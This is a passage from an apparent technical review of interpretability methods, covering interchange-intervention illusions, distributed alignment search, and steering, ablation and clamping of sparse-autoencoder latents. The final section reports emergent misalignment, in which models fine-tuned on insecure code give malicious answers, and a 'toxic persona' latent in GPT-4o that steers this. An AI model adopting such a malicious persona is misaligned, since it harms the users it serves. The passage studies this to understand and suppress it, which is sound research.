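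Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a mechanism by which such misleading successes can arise. They study interchange interventions, which replace part of a model's state with the value it took on another input. If h is the current activity, h′ the activity on the other input and v a direction of length one, the intervention gives

h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

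Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its internal activity has three coordinates, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The first coordinate is *disconnected*, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero on every input. Only the third carries x from input to output.

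Suppose the current input is 1, so the activity is (1, 0, 1), and the other input is 5, with activity (5, 0, 5). A successful intervention should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the intervention copies | Activity afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
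| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The fourth row shows the illusion, using the mixed direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The value along v is 1/√2 on the first input and 5/√2 on the second, and the difference comes entirely from the disconnected coordinate. Multiplying this difference, 4/√2, by v gives (2, 2, 0), so the intervention raises the first two coordinates by 2 each. The rise in the first has no effect on the output, but the rise in the second is doubled, which adds 4. The output changes exactly as it would if v carried the number, even though the third coordinate, which actually carries it, hasn't changed.

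Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave milk to", the model correctly supplies "Mary". According to earlier work, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position the repeated name occupied, and heads in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads and contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless looked for a direction inside it using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that interchanges along it have the desired effect on the output.

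The researchers found such a direction. Interchanges along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds. The matrix that carries the MLP's activity onwards turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that activity don't affect its output. Removing the part of the direction in those dimensions reduced the effect to 13.5%, even though that part has no effect by itself. Copying the MLP's entire activity, instead of only its activity along this direction, slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. DAS could also find a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

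The mechanism could also explain the results of Hase and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger model, is approximately equivalent to intervening along a single direction. Such an edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant path in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first apply the deletion test to the toy network's third coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues treat as faithful. Deleting the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an interchange along this vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would classify the faithful direction as an illusion too.

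The calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as the definition of an interchange requires, restores the full output of 5 for both the faithful and the mixed direction. Without rescaling, the mixed direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the faithful one. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network with either convention, which supports Wu and colleagues on the toy example. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the coordinates exchanges the roles of the directions. The test has more to distinguish in the MLP in GPT-2 Small, whose output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

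Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended the log-odds measure by arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three components as strong as this one would change the answer. For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer and would probably fail on other facts.

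If better experiments confirmed the effect, Wu and colleagues would call it "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That fairly describes what the network can be made to do. However, both groups find that the layer 8 MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions, which is the important point for the use claim. An intervention there can shift the model's preference without revealing how the model normally forms it.

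### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

Trained directions often change the output more than copying the entire state does, which is odd if the effect measures what the network computes. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain the excess. Let Δ be the difference between the two states, and let w describe how sensitive the output is to a small change in each coordinate. To first order, copying the whole state changes the output by w · Δ, and copying only the part along a direction d changes it by

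(d · w)(d · Δ)

These effects add up to w · Δ over any complete set of perpendicular directions. One effect can therefore exceed the total only if the others combined change the output in the opposite direction.

They give an example in two dimensions. Let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does copying along Δ. Copying along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and copying along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect because it also moves the state along the second coordinate, which the input never changed, so the larger effect doesn't show that this direction isolates the concept better. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This second case has the form of the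 illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

A training objective that rewards larger effects will favour such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models at the last internal state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. Directions trained with DAS's usual objective had a median effect between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large as that, depending on the model. When the researchers changed only the objective, so that directions were trained to match the effect of replacing the entire input, the median effect was within 3% of that target.

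They then mapped six smaller models, treating each part of a sentence at each layer as one site. DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input reached. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a positive effect although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. They ran largely through attention, since holding the later attention patterns fixed removed 75% of the summed effect at these sites. A trained direction can apparently make later heads attend to a token that they would not otherwise attend to.

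The difference between the average states for two classes of input, a direction not trained for its effect, usually had about the same effect as copying the whole state, or a little less. The excess effect of the trained directions therefore most likely comes from their training objective, and SAEs are trained on a different kind of objective.

### Null clusters of latents that steered as well as real ones

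In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for groups of SAE latents that jointly represent a model's uncertainty. For example, a model could use a point in a triangle to represent its uncertainty about which of three situations a text describes, with each corner standing for certainty about one of them. Levinson grouped the 16,384 latents of an SAE for the open model Gemma 2 9B by their directions, and selected 13 clusters whose activity seemed to fit a triangle or a tetrahedron. For comparison, he divided the latents into groups at random and kept the three that passed the same geometric screening.

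In one test, Levinson steered the model by pushing its activity towards a corner, then asked another language model whether the resulting text matched the corner's description. The eight real clusters with descriptions reliable enough for this test scored between 0.118 and 0.419, while the three null clusters scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358. Only one real cluster scored higher than the best null cluster. Across all 24 pairings of a real cluster with a null one, the real cluster scored higher in 12, the number expected by chance.

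A test without intervention distinguished real clusters from null clusters better than steering did. A cluster passed if a text's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the cluster. Five of the 13 real clusters passed on at least one of two kinds of sample, and none of the null clusters did. Levinson therefore doesn't treat most of the steering scores as confirmation of the geometry.

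Three null clusters are a small comparison group, and they contain real latents in mixed-up groups, so their success is only weak evidence against the labels of individual latents. But these directions were fitted to the model's activity, not trained for their effect on the output, so the explanation that accounts for DAS doesn't apply here.

### How far the results carry over to SAE latents

Apart from the null clusters, the most striking failures came from interventions optimised to produce the desired output. An SAE's directions are instead trained for reconstruction and sparsity, so a clamp whose effect matches the feature's label still confirms a prediction, unlike an edit trained to produce that effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz limit their claims because they tested interchanges, not steering, and because the effects of a sparse dictionary's parts need not add up to the effect of the whole.

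The network with three coordinates shows how reconstruction can help. Its activity always lies along (1, 0, 1), so an SAE that reconstructed it well with one latent would learn that direction, since including the dormant second coordinate would make the reconstruction worse. Clamping the latent to its value on input 5 would produce (5, 0, 5), the network's normal state on that input, and the output would change through the third coordinate as usual.

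*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions start out random and stay frozen during training. A version with a softer form of this restriction explained only 6% less variance than its unrestricted counterpart. Good overall reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses any particular direction.

Choosing a better site for the clamp reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues clamped their latents. In the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Makelov's team found no direction that every later component ignores, so the strict version of the illusion, with a fully disconnected part, can't occur there. But the 4,300 sites where DAS had an effect and whole-state copying did not were also in the residual stream.

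Clamping also lacks a safeguard that interchanges have, because the researcher chooses how far to move the activity along a direction. An interchange can move it only as far as two real inputs differ, which is why the toy illusion needs the disconnected coordinate to supply the movement. With a clamp, setting the dormant coordinate to 2 changes the output from 1 to 5 without changing any other coordinate. A large clamp could also activate a dormant direction that overlaps only slightly with the clamped one, much like the latent that is read only above 5.

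These experiments are evidence about how often a clamp would succeed even if the label misdescribed the latent's role. They don't show that the label of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, or of any other particular latent, is wrong. Such successes could be common when researchers search through many latents and strengths for the ones that steer best, because this search, like training, selects for effect on behaviour, though less efficiently. There is less reason to expect them when researchers choose a latent from its activating texts alone and fix the clamping strength in advance.

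## How much of the effect comes from the size of the push?

Fixing the strength of a clamp in advance prevents a search for the strength that works best, but the result may still not hold in ordinary operation. Anthropic held the bridge latent at ten times the highest value it had reached on the SAE's training data, so no text in that data had put the model in such a state. Dividing the effect by ten may not give the effect at the natural maximum, because the model's layers are non-linear and its response need not be proportional to the size of the push.

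Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of the problem. Let F(x) be some measure of the output when the model's activity is x, let x₁ be one natural state, and let ζ be a vector at right angles to every difference between natural states. Now define

F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The extra term is zero on every natural state, so F′ and F agree there. But a push v changes F′ by ζ · v more than it changes F. If v has a component in a direction along which natural states never vary, we can choose ζ to make that difference any number. Two models can therefore behave identically on all ordinary inputs and respond in opposite ways to the same push, so a model's response to the push doesn't necessarily show how it handles ordinary inputs.

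This proof requires a push in a direction along which natural states never vary, and an SAE direction learned from natural text may not meet that condition. Clamping a latent far above its natural maximum creates the same problem even if the direction isn't new, because the model can respond differently outside the natural range. One example is the hypothetical latent that affects a later component only at activations above 5.

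### A label written from the highest values

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" also comes from an extreme, the passages on which the latent is most active. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Aizi (2024) read Anthropic's graph of how well the label fits as showing that the median text on which the latent is active scores 0, meaning the label is irrelevant to it. On his reading, the label fits only at very high activations, which he estimated by eye at less than 10% of the total. He compared it to calling water "the drowning liquid", a name that is accurate only in extreme conditions.

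Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, interpreted the same graphs similarly. He would trust the labels only above an activation level of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which few activations reach. Templeton and colleagues had suggested several reasons why the labels fit weaker activations less well. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, weak activations might mark related ideas, or the SAE might separate concepts imperfectly. They also acknowledged that a label might be slightly wrong about what a latent does, with the error easier to see at low activations.

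A commenter on Aizi's post suggested weighting each activation by its size, because a simple count gives too much weight to small activations, whose removal harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. In a made-up example, suppose 10% of a latent's activations are on text about the bridge and average 0.6 of its maximum, while the other 90% are on unrelated text and average 0.05. The bridge activations then contribute 0.060 of the overall average of 0.105, or 57% of the latent's total activity, even though they are only 10% of the count.

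That defence of the label is fair, but it doesn't extend to the clamp. A label taken from the top 20 passages and a clamp at 10× both describe the latent at or beyond the top of its range, so their agreement doesn't test what the latent does at its usual values. Aizi noted that someone who only wants to push a model towards a trait can set the latent as high as they like, but someone who uses the "code error" latent as an alarm depends on its ordinary values and would get many false alarms.

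### States that the model does not normally reach

Other interventions besides large clamps also put a model in unusual states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activity with the activity left by three common techniques: adding the average difference between two classes of input, replacing the activity with an SAE's reconstruction of it, and swapping activity between inputs along directions found by a form of DAS. With all three, the altered states differed from the natural distribution by more than samples of natural states differed from one another. Anthropic's clamp avoids the divergence caused by SAE reconstruction by adding the reconstruction error back, but it then adds its own push to the activity.

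Grant and colleagues stress that such a departure doesn't by itself invalidate a method. Some departures are harmless because they don't affect the later layers, like changes to the disconnected coordinate in Makelov and colleagues' network. The harmful ones activate a "hidden pathway", which corresponds to that network's dormant coordinate. Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network with three units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A and a score of zero means class B. The third unit is inactive on every natural input.

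They take two class B inputs and add the average difference between the classes to each. Both inputs now count as class A, but one does only because the push switches on the third unit. So even a push of natural size can use a hidden pathway. The other input reaches class A through the first unit, as one of the natural class A inputs does. Extending their arithmetic to larger pushes on this second input gives the following results.

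| Size of push | First unit | Second unit | Third unit (normally silent) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1× | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2× | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5× | 1.25 | 2 | 5.5 | 8.75 |

The network classifies the input as A at all three strengths. At 1×, the score comes from the network's normal mechanism. At 2×, half of it comes from the unit that natural inputs never activate, and at 5×, 63% does. Someone who saw only the classifications would count three successes and not know that the mechanism had changed.

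Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for the same thing in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models chose between singular and plural verbs, or between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so that they knew which interventions used them. Standard measures of how far an altered state lies from natural ones were a poor guide to which interventions these were. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. If so, needing a large push doesn't show that a result is spurious.

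Liu and Chen then examined the unmodified models, forcing later neurons back into their natural ranges to see how much each decision depended on out-of-range activity. In any model and task, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds depended heavily on such activity. For pushes along the average difference between classes, at up to five times its natural size, the figure was at most 0.2%. This is the best evidence that overshooting need not work through strange mechanisms. But the check caught at most 2.6% of planted successes in which every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unusual. They also didn't clamp SAE latents, and a latent at ten times its maximum may be further from natural activity than their pushes were.

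### From one maximum to five

Guo and colleagues did push along SAE directions, and they compared small steps with large ones. They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer. For a very small push along a latent's direction d, calculus predicts the effect. The output changes by the size of the push times the slope of F along d, which one backward pass through the model supplies. The measured counterpart comes from pushing by ε in both directions:

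T = [F(x + εd) − F(x − εd)] / 2ε

If the model responds in proportion, T stays equal to the slope however large ε becomes.

For small steps, T and the slope agreed almost perfectly. T had the predicted sign in all 380 latent-task pairs, and the median ratio of T to the slope was between 1.000 and 1.001, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues then tried pushes of one, two and five times each latent's maximum activation on two groups of latents. One group was chosen by a statistical measure of importance, and the other by how strongly each latent was associated with the output in a linear regression. The table gives the range across the four models for pushes of one and five times the maximum.

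| Share of latent–task pairs or answers | One maximum | Five maxima |
|---|---|---|
| Slope wrong by more than half, chosen by importance | 4–24% | 65–74% |
| Slope wrong by more than half, chosen by regression | 7–15% | 39–60% |
| Top first token of answer changed, chosen by importance | 5–22% | 30–68% |
| Top first token of answer changed, chosen by regression | 2–7% | 15–34% |

Up to about the top of the natural range, the effect of a small push usually predicts the effect of a larger one. At five times the maximum, it usually doesn't for the first group and often doesn't for the second. We therefore can't calculate the effect at the maximum by dividing the effect at five times the maximum by five. The result could be too high or too low, because a response can accelerate or level off.

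Pushes at one maximum seldom changed the model's preferred answer, while pushes at five maxima did so several times as often. Demonstrations meant to visibly change the output will therefore tend to use strengths at which the effect is no longer proportional to the push. These pushes were added only at the last token of the prompt. Clamping at every token could have a larger effect at the same strength, and that effect might stop being proportional at a different strength.

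### One latent at several strengths

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, which deals with whole passages of text, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe a grid whose rows are different kinds of push (one latent, several latents together, or a random direction) and whose columns are different strengths. A typical demonstration covers only one cell, the labelled latent at one strength that works.

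They filled in more of the grid with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts included open-ended questions, such as what fascinates the model, and practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. At every token, they added a latent's unit-length direction multiplied by c. On a token where the latent is off, this is the same as clamping it to c. They set the range of c by the length of the model's activation vector instead of the latent's maximum activation, so their strengths don't convert into Anthropic's multiples of that maximum.

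The top-ranked latent in Qwen had the label "philosophy of mind". A push of +500 put none of the core philosophical words into 45 answers to practical requests, while a push of +1,000 put them into 25 of the 45, so only the larger push supported the label. At +1,000 the text had also deteriorated badly, with lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total) down to 39% of the normal level. In Llama, the top latent's vocabulary was absent from practical answers at strengths up to +5 and appeared in 50% to 80% of them at +10, with no loss of diversity. A push can therefore be large enough to confirm a label without degrading the text.

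Changing the strength of the "AI self-disclaimer" latent in Gemma had an effect that the label gave no reason to expect. An example of a self-disclaimer is a model saying that it has no feelings because it is an AI. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen collected 36 answers to open-ended questions at each strength.

| Push | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers in a "we" voice | Lexical diversity (normal = 1) |
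|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 0.36 |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 1.00 |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0.89 |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 0.51 |

At −200 the disclaimers became less common, as expected from the label. But every answer was now in a collective voice ("We could say we'd go with…"), and the text was as varied as usual. A researcher who counted only disclaimers would have recorded a success for the label and missed the larger change. The 61.1% of answers that still contained a disclaimer also used "we", so the push did not simply replace one behaviour with the other.

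The upward pushes don't support the label either. Disclaimers were already near their ceiling, so +200 had no room to raise them, and at +400 they became rarer as the text broke down. The study also doesn't establish that −200 is a natural strength. Its size is about a quarter of the length of the model's activation vector, but a negative push larger than the latent's own value takes the latent below zero, which the SAE never does.

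The corresponding result in Qwen is weaker. The researchers asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and pushed along a latent that they had also labelled "AI self-disclaimer". At a strength of +500, disclaimers fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, the opposite of the change expected from the label, and the model answered in a contemplative voice instead. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength avoided heavy repetition, compared with 89 without the push.

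Some of the apparent effect of strength may also come from a poor label. When two other labellers saw the latent's top texts without knowing its name, both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, and neither mentioned disclaimers. Given that description, a contemplative voice is not very surprising. A sweep across strengths can expose a poor label but can't separate its effect from that of strength.

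### Why broken text can pass as a success

A result at high strength counts only if the text is still coherent, and the usual automatic checks for this were unreliable. The standard detector flags answers that are very short, repeat one word six times in a row or contain a long run of one character. The Qwen answers at +500 just described had 0.46 of normal lexical diversity, but the detector flagged none of them because the model was repeating phrases instead of single words. In one group of answers where it flagged nothing, diversity was down to 0.35.

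Another common check measures how improbable the steered text is under the model without steering. This check tended to favour the wrong answers. Broken text passed because its recycled phrases are easy to predict, while the contemplative answers failed because a change of voice is unexpected. In a later test by Anthropic, the model's general capabilities suffered when the steering strength was outside a certain range, but staying within such a range helps only if the measure used to set it can detect the damage.

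Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested how common coherent changes of behaviour are. They fixed a rule in advance and applied it to the 50 top-ranked latents in Qwen, using 12,000 answers. The rule flagged one latent, but its steered text was just words and commas repeated endlessly, so the screen found no further clean switch.

That null result is hard to interpret. Qwen's text was deteriorating at the strengths that changed its voice, so little coherent text remained in which a switch could have appeared. The rule also missed the contemplative voice that the researchers already knew about, partly because it relied on the check that penalises unexpected text. They therefore don't estimate how often latents behave this way, and they didn't run the screen on Gemma or Llama, where steered text deteriorated less.

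### Pushes of the same size in other directions

A control push of the same size in a different direction can separate the effect of size from that of direction. If the activity has length one and a researcher adds a push of length k at right angles to it, the new length is √(1 + k²), and the cosine of the angle between the old and new activity is 1/√(1 + k²). Each later layer rescales the activity to a standard length before using it. When the cosine is 0.64, the original content reaches the next layer at 64% of its usual strength, whatever the direction of the push. Any large push should do some damage for this reason alone.

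Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched three kinds of push on both quantities: the philosophy latent in Qwen at −1,000; the same latent combined with the self-disclaimer latent and one labelled "wonder/cosmos", each at −500; and 50 random directions at −1,000. The combined push had an unusual effect on practical requests, with the model keeping the layout of a recipe but filling it with invented codes such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)". The researchers counted the answers that contained such placeholders.

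| Push on Qwen | New length ÷ old | Cosine | Lexical diversity | Answers with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy latent alone | 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1 of 90 |
| Three latents together | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 7 of 72 |
| Random directions | 1.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 6 of 2,400 |

Random pushes reduced the variety of the text exactly as much as the philosophy latent did, which suggests that this part of the damage comes from the size of the push. The placeholders do not come from size, because they were about 39 times as frequent with the three latents together as with random directions, and most of the six random cases were false alarms, such as an ordinary abbreviation in brackets. However, the latents produced only seven cases, and four of them came from the recipe prompt.

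The researchers also suppressed five other sets of three latents, chosen to be active on practical text and matched for size. None produced a placeholder in 360 answers, although the standard detector flagged up to 54% of the answers from one set as degenerate. So suppressing three latents that carry content isn't enough to produce placeholders. Suppressing each of the original three alone at −500 left the practical answers intact, and the researchers conclude that the three matter jointly although no single one is necessary.

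That comparison partly confounds the number of pushes with their total size, because three pushes of 500 in nearly perpendicular directions add up to a push of about 955. In Llama, three latents together at −10 produced degenerate text in 21% of practical answers, while one latent at −10 produced none. When the researchers strengthened the push on the single latent to −17.9, which matched the length of the combined push, the figure rose to 12.5%, and lexical diversity fell to 0.27, slightly below the 0.30 with three latents. Most of the apparent joint effect in Llama therefore came from size. Random pushes of the same length, however, produced no degenerate text in 120 answers and left diversity at 0.90. In Gemma, a combined upward push damaged 58% of practical answers, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of equal length.

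The size of a push can therefore determine whether a labelled behaviour appears at all, and it accounts for some of the accompanying damage. It doesn't explain why equal pushes in different directions produce such different text. If clamping the bridge latent brings up the bridge and random pushes of the same size never do, the bridge direction is clearly special in some way. That isn't enough to confirm its label, because the three Qwen directions were special too, and their effects on a recipe for tomato soup had little to do with philosophy, disclaimers or wonder.

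## Does removing the latent remove the behaviour?

Most clamping demonstrations test only sufficiency. To test necessity, a researcher has to ablate the latent on prompts where it is already active and the model shows the behaviour.

### Ablation and negative clamps

For an ablation, the clamping formula reduces to

x′ = x − fⱼ(x) dⱼ

Removing the latent subtracts only the SAE's estimate of the latent's contribution at each token. Where the latent is off, the activity doesn't change.

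Clamping a latent to a large negative value goes well beyond ablating it. Suppose the latent's natural maximum is m and the researcher clamps it to −5m. At a token where the latent is at m, ablation subtracts m times the latent's direction, while the clamp subtracts 6m times that direction, so five-sixths of what the clamp subtracts is in excess of the latent's own contribution. At a token where the latent is off, ablation does nothing, but the clamp still subtracts 5m times the direction.

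Two of Anthropic's results depend on negative clamps: the model ignored a bug when the code error latent was clamped to −5×, and it called itself a person when the assistant latent was clamped to −2×. Templeton and colleagues offer the second result as evidence for their speculation that the latent plays an important role in Claude's assistant persona. The result fits that idea, but the test is to clamp the latent to zero. If the persona survives at zero and disappears only at −2×, the negative clamp has produced new behaviour rather than just removing the latent's contribution, much as pushing Gemma's "AI self-disclaimer" latent negative produced a collective "we".

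### What mattered to Claude 3 Sonnet's answers

Templeton and colleagues also ran true ablations, removing one latent at one token position at a time. They measured the effect on F(x), the difference between the model's logits for two possible next tokens. (A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.) The ablation effect of latent j is

F(x) − F(x − fⱼ(x) dⱼ)

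Each effect takes a separate run of the model. With 300 latents active per token, a 15-token prompt would need 4,500 runs. Attribution is a cheap approximation:

Aⱼ = fⱼ(x) (∇F(x) · dⱼ)

The gradient ∇F(x) gives the rate at which F changes with each entry of x, and its dot product with dⱼ gives the slope of F along the latent's direction. Multiplying this slope by the latent's activation gives its attribution, which predicts how much F would fall if the latent were set to zero and F were linear. A latent with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.5 has an attribution of 1, so removing it should reduce the first token's lead by about one logit. A single backward pass gives the gradient needed for every latent. The estimate fails where F has levelled off, because the slope there is close to zero even if removing the latent's whole contribution would lower F.

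The researchers checked this approximation on two prompts by ablating every active latent. The ablation effect had a correlation of 0.81 with attribution, but only 0.12 with the latent's activation without the gradient.

One of the prompts was *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*, and the researchers compared the completions "sad" and "happy". By either measure, the two most important latents were one for a need or desire to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness latent was active on "John feels", before the model produced an emotion word. When the researchers ranked latents by activation instead, ignoring those that fire on the start of the text, the latent for the desire to be alone still came first, but a latent for "be" in phrases like "want to be" came second and one for the word "alone" came third.

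The other prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The model answered Sacramento, and the researchers measured that answer's lead over Albany. The five latents with the largest ablation effects had labels for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which roughly match the steps a person would take to reach the answer. The Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activation, and the California latent 97th. Of the ten latents with the largest ablation effects, only three were among the ten most active, while eight were among the ten with the highest attribution.

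The researchers then changed the question to one about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, with "Boston" as the expected completion. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivalries, enemies and competitors, while the California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect. This is what we would expect if the labels are right, and it is hard to explain if all these latents only mark the general subject.

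Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant case "a somewhat cherry-picked example". With other baseline tokens, they sometimes found latents broadly related to trivia questions or geography, which they suspect push the model towards naming some city rather than a particular one. On some other prompts, the important latents mostly described the input or the output, and they found no interesting steps in between.

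Even so, these experiments bear more directly on the use claim than the clamps do, because they start from the model's ordinary activity and remove only activity that is already present. However, they measure how much the answer's lead shrinks, which can happen without the answer changing. They also mostly concern latents other than those in the famous demonstrations. The addition latent is an exception. It was among the ten latents with the strongest attribution when the model ran code involving an addition function, and clamping it had made the model add where it should have multiplied, so it has some support from both attribution and clamping.

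### A toy model with known directions

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a small network whose correct directions can be read from its weights, whereas nobody knows Claude's in advance. The network compresses 32 artificial concepts into eight dimensions and then reconstructs them. It represents 22 of them well and drops the ten least important.

Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activity, keeping only the k most active latents on each input. He compared a good SAE (k = 4) with a deliberately poor one (k = 13). For each of the 22 concepts, he found the latent whose direction was closest to the correct one, ignoring sign. By the usual standard, a concept is recovered if the cosine between the two directions is at least 0.90.

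Bal then ablated each latent when only its concept was present, and steered with it when the concept was absent. He divided the change in the concept's output by the average change in the other concepts' outputs. This ratio, the specificity, is high if an intervention affects its target and little else, and about 1 if it affects everything equally.

| | Good SAE, first run | Good SAE, re-run | Poor SAE, first run | Poor SAE, re-run |
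|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts recovered | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | about 2 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Latents that never fired for their concept | 2 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 133.8 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 149.9 | 37.7 | 21.4 | 16.9 |

Bal claimed in the title of a forum post on the first run, *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (mohamed_bal, 2026), that 77% of "recovered" features were causally inert. That figure is the 17 of 22 in the table, and it counts every closest match, however poor. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above the bar for recovery, with a cosine of 0.92. The paper's abstract repeats the error by describing the 77% as a share of the features that passed.

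For the re-run, Bal fixed the order of the arithmetic so that the same code would always give the same result on the same system. The poor SAE then trained to quite different weights. It recovered 18 concepts, but three of the 18 latents never fired when their concept was present (four of 19 on a Windows build). The other 15 did fire, as did 20 of the 22 latents recovered in the good SAE, so removing them could have an effect. Bal says that the qualitative finding survived, which is true for the good SAE, but the headline rate did not survive.

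Ablating the five latents that failed had no effect, yet steering with them worked very well, with specificities from 143 to 310. This happened because pairs of concepts shared one line in opposite directions. In the good SAE, for example, concept 1 lies along a latent's direction and concept 8 lies almost exactly opposite. The latent fires on every sample of concept 1 but on none of the 500 samples of concept 8, because an SAE's encoder never outputs negative values. Ablating the latent on concept 8 changes nothing because it is already at zero, but forcing it to a negative value produces concept 8.

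So a researcher who labelled this latent "concept 1" and clamped it far below zero would also be pushing the network towards concept 8. The negative side of a direction can evidently carry its own concept, though the toy network doesn't show that Claude's latents come in such pairs. The null ablation is misleading too, because the network does represent concept 8 along that line, even though the SAE has no active latent for it.

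Bal also tried the method on an existing SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and estimating their directions from example prompts. Only seven passed, even with a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired for its concept. The median specificity was 1.63 for ablation (95% interval 0.05 to 5.34) and 2.23 for steering (0.69 to 3.54). Seven latents are too few to conclude much about real SAEs, but neither interval rules out the possibility that an intervention affects other concepts as much as its target concept.

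### The same latent pushed up and down

Larger studies have both increased and decreased the activity of latents linked to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for latents behind this change in OpenAI's GPT-4o. From an SAE with 2.1 million latents, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the harmful training. They steered GPT-4o with each and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

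The strongest of the ten latents activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers labelled it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models given the harmful training. In both cases, the researchers used the largest steering strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

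The researchers had picked the ten latents for their steering effect, so steering upward was almost certain to work. Suppression is better evidence because the misaligned models had acquired their behaviour from training, and the latent had become more active in them without clamping. But subtracting a fixed amount at every token can take a latent well below zero, so this too is a negative push rather than an ablation.

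Other results in the paper suggest a less direct link between the latent and the behaviour. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the latent's activity rose substantially but the misalignment score stayed at 0%, so a natural rise of that size was not enough to cause misalignment. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, though steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire could produce those errors. No single latent reproduced the mixture of misbehaviour in any of the trained models.

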